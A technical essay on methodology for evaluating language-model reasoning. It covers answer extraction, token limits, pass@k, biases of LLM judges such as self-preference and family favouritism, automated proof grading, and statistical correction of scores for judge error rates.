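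One of the seven papers reported that training raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 28.8 points with correct rewards, 21.4 points with random rewards and 16.4 points with rewards for format alone. Random and format rewards can hardly teach a model mathematics, so much of the gain must have come from making better use of what the model could already do.

But the essay compares scores from different evaluations, which weakens its case. Better settings might raise the trained model's score as well as the starting model's, so the trained model could still score higher. A cleaner test would run both models under the same good settings, as Hochlehnert and colleagues did for the models they could download.

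In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) graded the same model outputs twice to isolate the effect of answer extraction. The first grading used extractors from public evaluation code, several of which look first or only for a boxed answer. The second used one extractor that also accepts an answer stated in the text. Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, each a base model and its RL-trained version, the average gain on multiple-choice tests of science and general knowledge was 22.5 points with the public extractors and 4.0 with the single extractor. Thus 82% of the reported improvement came from where the models wrote their answers. The estimate was 77% when based on language models' independent reading of the responses.

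Lyu's result was quite different for mathematics with free-form answers. Both base and trained models boxed nearly all their answers to MATH-500 and GSM8K problems, so extractors that look only for a box added almost nothing to the gain. In a 32-billion-parameter pair trained by another method, almost none of the multiple-choice gain came from format. Extraction can therefore account for most of a reported gain or hardly any of it, and the only way to know is to re-grade the stored outputs.

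### Equal limits, equal totals or enough room

Evaluators can make a comparison fair in several ways, and each measures something different. The simplest is to give every sample the same token limit, as Yue and colleagues did for their base and RL-trained models. This shows which solver does better when every answer must be cut off at that length, for example because users will not wait longer. It shows which solver is better at mathematics only if few samples from either one reach the limit.

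Comparing solvers at equal total tokens shows which one achieves more with the same amount of output. Suppose solver A writes 4,000 tokens per sample and solves a problem 5% of the time, while solver B writes 16,000 and solves it 15% of the time. With 16 samples each, A has a 56% chance of solving the problem at least once and B has a 93% chance. With 256,000 tokens each, A gets 64 samples and its chance rises to 96%, while B still gets 16 samples and stays at 93%.

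*Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) compared long reasoning with direct answers from the same model in this way. At around 3,500 tokens, long reasoning was ahead at k = 1, but direct answers were ahead from k = 2. At the largest k tested, direct answers were ahead at every level of token use. When the solvers are different models, equal token counts do not mean equal computation, because a larger model uses more computation per token.

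An evaluator who wants to measure what each solver can do with enough room has to set the token limit so high that it rarely cuts off a solution. This is the right choice for claims about which problems a model can solve, but it takes the most compute. Some samples may remain unfinished at any limit, since some solutions wander or repeat themselves. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), about 9% of long-reasoning samples on AIME still reached a limit of 32,768 tokens. The study compares two modes of a model only if both produce readable answers at similar rates.

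If some samples remain unfinished, an evaluator can report a range for pass@1 by counting them all as wrong for the lower end and all as right for the upper end. For Qwen3.5-4B on AIME 2026, the range at 16,384 tokens is about 10% to 100%, which is too wide for a useful comparison. At 65,536 tokens, with at most 18% of samples cut off, the range is 75% to 93%.

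## Judge models that favour some solvers

A judge model can rank a weaker solver above a stronger one if it accepts more of the weaker solver's wrong answers. Errors made at the same rate for every solver distort all their scores in a similar way. The risk of uneven errors is greatest when the judge and a solver come from the same family, a series of related models from one developer. In the September 2026 audit of CoT-Pass@k, for example, one Qwen model judged eight Qwen solvers and two Gemma solvers.

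### Judging related and unrelated models

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested how much the judge's model family matters. They used 37 open-weight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 series, and counted base models as separate families. The problems came from nine datasets, including AIME, GSM8K, Sudoku puzzles and general-knowledge questions. The judge received a problem and a solver's response but no reference answer. It reasoned step by step and then marked the response correct or incorrect.

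Their main measure, verifier gain, describes a system that draws samples until the judge accepts one and then submits it. With unlimited attempts, the system's accuracy is the share of accepted samples that are correct, p(1 − r)/a in the notation used earlier. Verifier gain is this share minus the solver's own accuracy:

gain = p(1 − r)/a − p = p(1 − p)(1 − r − f)/a

The factor 1 − r − f is the judge's acceptance rate for correct samples minus its acceptance rate for wrong ones. If the two rates are equal, the gain is zero. Suppose a solver is right half the time and the judge rejects 10% of correct samples. The gain is then 31.8 points if the judge accepts 20% of wrong samples, but only 10 points if it accepts 60% of them.

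The formula does not account for differences between problems, so Lu and colleagues compared it with real resampling for 144 solver-judge pairs, with up to ten attempts per problem. The predicted gains tracked the measured ones, more closely at ten attempts than at three.

Gains were smallest when a model judged its own solutions, somewhat larger when it judged those of other models in its family, and largest when it judged those of other families. The paper shows this order in charts but does not give the average gains as numbers. As judges, more accurate solvers also accepted more wrong solutions from themselves and other models in their family, but slightly fewer from other families. For Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, post-training made the models better at solving problems and at judging other families' solutions, but it reduced the gain from judging their own.

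Part of this pattern follows from the definition of the gain. A judge with r = 10% and f = 20% adds 31.8 points to a solver that is right half the time, but only 7.6 points to one that is right 90% of the time. A strong model that judges itself is judging a strong solver, while many of the solvers from other families are weaker. Self-checking would therefore look worse even if the judge's error rates were the same for every solver.

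False acceptance rates avoid this problem, but comparing them across solvers can still mislead, because a strong solver's mistakes may be harder for any judge to catch. A better test would keep the solver fixed and change only the judge.

Strong models may also gain little from judging themselves because they have already checked their work. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

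### Similar models and shared mistakes

Lu and colleagues also measured how similar the models' solutions were, using an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. Across 108 pairs of models from different families, when the solver's solutions were more similar to the judge's, the judge accepted more wrong ones and the gain was smaller.

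In the 24 pairs where the judge and solver came from the same family, greater similarity also went with more false acceptances, but the gain did not clearly fall. A second measure of similarity, based on the probability the judge assigns to the solver's text, gave the same result. So the evidence that a less similar judge helps more comes only from comparisons between families.

Judges probably favour solvers similar to themselves because similar models make similar mistakes. Sun and colleagues found that judges often solve the problem themselves and then check whether the answers match. Such a judge accepts a wrong answer whenever it makes the same mistake. For example, if it repeats 60% of its own earlier mistakes but only 15% of an unrelated model's, its false acceptance rate is 60% for itself and 15% for the other model. This explanation is an inference, because Lu and colleagues compared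 the wording of solutions, not the mistakes in them.

Judges from different families can also accept the same wrong answers. Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, tested judges on 185 expert-level problems, 30 of which the solver had got wrong. Claude Opus and OpenAI's Codex each rated their confidence in every answer, and the researchers accepted the 105 answers that each judge rated highest. Opus's 105 included eight wrong answers and Codex's included seven, with four appearing in both sets. If the two judges' errors had been unrelated, about two would have appeared in both.

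### Self-preference on problems with known answers

Early work on self-preference used tasks without a right answer. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) studied models that rate their own text above text that people consider equally good, and found that this preference was stronger in models that were better at recognising their own text. But a model that prefers its own summary may be right to do so, and researchers can check whether a preference is justified when they use tasks with known answers.

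In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 judge models compare their own solutions with those of seven other models. Each judge saw each pair of unlabelled solutions in both orders and chose the better one or declared a tie. The problems came from a general-knowledge test, a programming test and MATH-500.

Most self-preference was justified. On MATH-500 problems where only one of the two solutions was correct, Qwen2.5-72B was right 97% of the time when it chose its own solution. But when its own solution was the wrong one, it still chose it 86% of the time. Both figures can hold because such a strong model is rarely wrong when the other model is right. The 86% is an average that weights the seven opponents equally, however few problems each comparison contained.

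Judges chose their own wrong solutions less often when they reasoned before deciding. The table's last column shows related models trained to reason at length.

| Judge, MATH-500 | Immediate verdict | Short reasoning first | Version trained for long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% | 19.3% | 17.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.5% | 27.0% | 24.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.0% | 56.2% | 34.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.5% | 22.8% | 15.3% |
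| Llama-3.3-70B | 34.3% | 21.2% | 17.6% |

These figures still do not show favouritism, because a judge that couldn't solve a problem may be unable to recognise the right solution and might choose a wrong one, whichever solver wrote it.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added the missing control. They took problems on which the judge's own answer was wrong or inferior and measured the probability that the judge voted for it. They then replaced that answer with another model's wrong or inferior answer to the same problem and measured the probability again. They count only the difference between the two probabilities as self-preference. The table shows results on MATH-500 for six of their 11 judges.

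| Judge | Vote for its own wrong answer | Excess over another model's wrong answer | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 54.1% | +20.0 points | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 49.1% | +12.4 points | 24 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.7% | +9.4 points | 29 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 42.7% | +1.4 points | 99 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 28.3% | −2.1 points | 73 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.6% | −5.1 points | 144 |

Across all tests, the control removed 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. On MATH-500 it removed 98.8%, and seven of the 11 judges gave their own wrong answers no extra support. But the 98.8% is an average in which judges that slightly disfavoured themselves offset those that favoured themselves. The extra support was statistically significant only for the two largest Qwen models, and only the 72-billion-parameter model's result, which is based on 20 problems, would remain significant after correcting for the number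 of judges tested.

Self-preference was more robust on the general-knowledge test, where it remained significant for seven of the 11 judges. It disappeared on the summaries from the 2024 study, where GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 gave their own inferior summaries 18 to 23 points less support than they gave other models' inferior summaries. This result depends on GPT-5's judgments of which summaries were inferior.

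The remaining excess could come from shared errors, because a judge's own wrong answer contains the mistake it just made and another model's may not. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test using only replacements with the same wrong answer as the judge's. The results were similar but less precise, which suggests that shared answers do not explain the whole excess.

They also found that reasoning before the verdict did not reliably reduce self-preference and seemed to increase it in Qwen models. This is consistent with the earlier result, because reasoning can help a judge reject wrong answers in general even if the judge still favours its own answers.

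### Shared errors, familiar style and leniency

A judge may accept too many of a solver's wrong answers because it makes the same mistakes, favours the solver's writing style, or accepts too many wrong answers from every solver. An evaluator can separate these causes by having the judge solve each problem first, then sorting the solvers' wrong answers by whether they match the judge's answer. The table illustrates each cause with invented acceptance rates.

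| Cause | Matching answer, related solver | Matching answer, unrelated solver | Different answer, related solver | Different answer, unrelated solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared errors | 60% | 60% | 10% | 10% |
| Familiar style | 30% | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| Leniency | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

With shared errors, the judge treats both solvers alike whenever they give the same answer. It still favours the related solver overall if that solver's mistakes match the judge's more often. If 70% of the related solver's wrong answers match the judge's and 20% of the unrelated solver's do, the judge accepts 45% of the related solver's wrong answers and 20% of the unrelated solver's.

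Leniency does less harm to a ranking by pass@1. If the judge accepts wrong answers at the same rate f for two solvers, and rejects correct answers at the same rate r, the gap between their measured scores is the true gap multiplied by 1 − r − f. With f = 30% and r = 5%, solvers with true scores of 50% and 40% get 62.5% and 56.0%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 6.5, but the order is still correct.

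In CoT-Pass@k, the judge sees only samples with the right final answer, so wrong answers it shares with a solver are unlikely to bias its verdicts. A preference for a familiar style could still bias them. In the September 2026 audit, however, the Gemma judge lowered pass@64 slightly more for Gemma solvers than for Qwen solvers, so it showed no sign of favouring its own family at k = 64.

### Early attempts to grade proofs

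If a problem asks for a proof, there is no final answer to compare with a key, so the judge's verdict is the score. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models four attempts at each of the six problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Two experienced competitors graded every proof out of seven points, for a maximum total of 42. Three judge models then graded the same proofs using a marking scheme, a verified solution and an example of grading.

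| Solver | Human graders | Claude 3.7 as judge | o3-mini as judge | o4-mini as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 | 12.6 | 15.2 | 18.4 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 19.3 | 19.6 | 13.8 |
| o3 | 9.1 | 21.8 | 20.4 | 13.2 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 23.3 | 21.3 | 15.9 |
| Claude 3.7 | 1.5 | 18.4 | 19.0 | 2.0 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 18.8 | 23.8 | 7.1 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 21.0 | 19.3 | 12.8 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 17.1 | 19.5 | 11.1 |

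The o3-mini judge raised its own score about 22-fold. The o4-mini judge was much closer to the human graders but ranked itself first, although the humans ranked it fourth. On average, it overrated the four OpenAI models by 8.5 points and the seven others by 2.8. Petrov and colleagues estimated that it gave OpenAI's proofs 41.3% more points, a statistically significant bias.

Claude 3.7, which Anthropic makes, gave its three highest totals to OpenAI models and favoured OpenAI's proofs by 8.1%. By the same measure, o3-mini, itself an OpenAI model, gave them 3.7% fewer points. Bias towards models from the same developer therefore does not explain the whole pattern. Presentation may explain part of it. Petrov and colleagues suggest that o3-mini rated QwQ highest because its attempts were simple to follow, and marked down two other models whose solutions were disorganised.

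The human scores are a good standard, but five solvers, including the four strongest, joined the test late, and their work was not fully anonymous to the graders.

### Judges of proofs in 2026

Judges have since become much better at this task when they have a reference solution. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) compared five judges with human graders on 200 olympiad proofs. A proof passed if it earned at least six points out of seven. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the human decision on 87.5% of the proofs, DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 86.0%, Claude Opus 4.7 on 85.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 84.0% and Gemma-4-31B on 79.5%.

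Most of the proofs were bad, so a judge that failed every proof would have agreed 71.5% of the time. The sample was too small to rank the top judges, but the two best cheap judges were statistically no worse than the expensive ones. Grading all 200 proofs cost $0.32 with GPT-OSS-120B and $32.45 with Claude Opus 4.7.

Grayzel then ran the three cheap judges on all 1,000 proofs in the collection. The human graders had passed 34.1% of these proofs. The table shows the results as error rates.

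| Judge | Bad proofs accepted (f) | Good proofs rejected (r) | Proofs passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 27.8% | 4.7% | 50.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 18.2% | 11.1% | 42.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.6% | 18.8% | 34.0% |
| Majority of the three | 16.2% | 8.8% | 41.8% |
| All three must agree | 6.8% | 22.3% | 31.0% |

Gemma marks proofs too generously and would give a pass rate of 51% instead of 34%. DeepSeek marks proofs down by about 0.8 points on average. Its pass rate is still almost exactly right because it accepts about as many bad proofs as it rejects good ones, but that depends on the mix of good and bad proofs. If every proof were good, DeepSeek would pass only 81% of them.

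The judges' error rates also vary between benchmarks. On 435 proofs from a second benchmark, DeepSeek rejected 39% of the good proofs, about twice its earlier rate. DeepSeek fell from first to last among the three judges in chance-corrected agreement, while Gemma rose from last to first.

This second test allowed a small check of whether a judge favours solvers from its own model family. Compared with human graders, the DeepSeek judge passed four fewer of the 145 proofs by an older DeepSeek model, seven fewer of Gemini's and ten fewer of o3's. The differences are consistent with a slight family preference but are too small to establish one.

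Judging is harder without a reference solution. In *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 888 university-level proofs written by models and had experts label them. They chose proofs on which a judge gave conflicting verdicts, so the error rates are higher than on a random sample.

| Judge | Bad proofs accepted (f) | Good proofs rejected (r) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.1% | 3.6% |
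| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.3% | 4.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.0% | 6.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning setting | 26.7% | 21.1% |

Claude Opus 4.8 accepted most of the bad proofs, while GPT-5.5 rejected a fifth of the good ones. Almost all of GPT-5.5's false rejections occurred because it was too strict, such as when it treated a conventional omission as a serious gap. Strong solvers tended to reject more bad proofs, but skill at writing proofs was only weakly related to overall accuracy in judging them, so an evaluator cannot choose a judge by its score as a solver.

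### Designing a fair check

The judge should come from a different family than any of the solvers in the comparison. Developer names don't reliably identify a model's family, because developers often train one company's model on another's output. For instance, Lu and colleagues counted DeepSeek's distilled models as a separate family from Qwen2.5, although most of them are Qwen models trained on solutions by DeepSeek-R1.

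Kong and colleagues rank solvers with a grader built from Intern-S2, which is also one of the solvers. Intern-S2 finished second from last on both parts of the benchmark, so there is no sign of strong favouritism. Ruling out favouritism would require measuring the grader's error rate separately for each solver.

The judge should not know which solver wrote a solution. In one test, Saldivar and Slivinski had a panel of four judges choose between their system's answer and the official one for nine disputed problems. Revealing the source of each answer changed the panel's decision on two of the nine. Removing names is only a partial safeguard, since models can sometimes recognise their own writing. The evaluator can also remove model-specific markers and show the judge only the final write-up, as long as the claim is about the write-up and not the longer reasoning behind it.

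The judge should read every solver's work with the same prompt, the same number of times and under the same token limit. That limit must also be high enough that the judge finishes equally often for each solver.

Most importantly, people should label a random selection of each solver's samples without seeing the judge's verdicts. The selection must include samples the judge rejected as well as those it accepted, because r cannot be measured from accepted samples alone. The evaluator can then calculate f and r separately for each solver, since a single pair of rates for the whole test would hide any favouritism.

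Scoring the samples again with a judge from another model family shows whether the result depends on the first judge. If the two judges rank the solvers differently, people need to read the disputed samples. Agreement is weaker evidence because judges can make the same mistakes, as those in Iyengar's data did.

Where a reference answer exists, the evaluator should also publish the standard score next to the verified one, as Taşaltı and colleagues recommend.

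### Correcting the score for judge errors

Once the error rates are known, an evaluator can estimate the true pass@1 from the measured one. The earlier formula for the acceptance rate is the same as

a = f + p(1 − r − f),

and solving for p gives

p = (a − f)/(1 − r − f).

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The correction can reverse a ranking, as in this example.

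| | Measured pass@1 (a) | Wrong samples accepted (f) | Correct samples rejected (r) | Corrected pass@1 (p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver A | 50% | 10% | 5% | 0.40/0.85 = 47.1% |
| Solver B | 48% | 2% | 10% | 0.46/0.88 = 52.3% |

Solver A led by two points because the judge accepted more of its wrong samples and rejected fewer of its correct ones. After the correction, Solver B leads by 5.2 points.

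The accuracy of the corrected scores depends on the estimated error rates. If people labelled 100 correct and 100 wrong samples from each solver, the uncertainty in f and r would give B's lead a standard error of about 3 points, even if the measured scores were exact. The lead would be about 1.8 standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive. With 400 samples of each kind per solver, it would be about 3.5 standard errors.

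The error rates must also come from the same kind of samples as the score. On held-out proofs that were hard to judge, the grader built by Kong and colleagues accepted 15.0% of the bad proofs and rejected 20.6% of the good ones. The same grader gave GPT-OSS-120B a score of 2.2% on their doctoral-level problems. Correcting that score with those error rates gives an impossible −20%, so the grader must accept far fewer than 15% of the bad proofs that GPT-OSS-120B normally writes.

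No correction works for a judge that accepts good and bad samples equally often, because 1 − r − f is then zero. DeepSeek V4-Flash was close to this in the audit of CoT-Pass@k, where changing a number in the reasoning had no measurable effect on its approval rate. If the metric is meant to catch flaws like these, the judge's verdicts provide no information about them.

### Why pass@k needs a correction for each problem

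If the error rates are the same on every problem, the formula works for pass@1 because the measured score is a linear function of p. At larger k the relationship is curved, so the evaluator has to correct each problem's acceptance rate before calculating pass@k.

Suppose solver A's 50% is the average over two equal groups of problems, with the judge accepting 90% of its samples on the first group and 10% on the second. With f = 10% and r = 5%, the true success rates are 94.1% and zero, which average to the 47.1% in the table. A's true pass@64 is 50%, because it can never solve a problem in the second group. Its measured pass@64 is 99.9%, because the judge wrongly accepts at least one of the 64 samples on almost every problem in that group.

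Applying the correction to the final score gives (0.999 − 0.10)/0.85, or 106%. Correcting the average first and then calculating pass@64 from a success rate of 47.1% gives almost 100%. Of the three methods, only correcting each problem separately gives 50%.

The acceptance rate on a single problem is uncertain. On a problem the solver cannot solve, a judge with f = 10% accepts 6.4 of 64 samples on average, but it accepts nine or more about one time in five. With nine accepted samples, the correction gives a success rate of 4.8% and a pass@64 of 96%, although the true value is zero.

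The error rates may also differ between problems. If the judge's 10% average comes from accepting every wrong answer on a tenth of the problems and none on the rest, applying f = 10% everywhere corrects every problem's score by the wrong amount.

At large k, it is therefore safer to have people read the accepted samples on problems where few samples passed or the judges disagree. One sound solution proves that the solver can solve the problem. If no accepted sample is sound, the evaluator can remove the credit for that problem without estimating the judges' error rate, but should check some rejected samples before counting the problem as unsolved.
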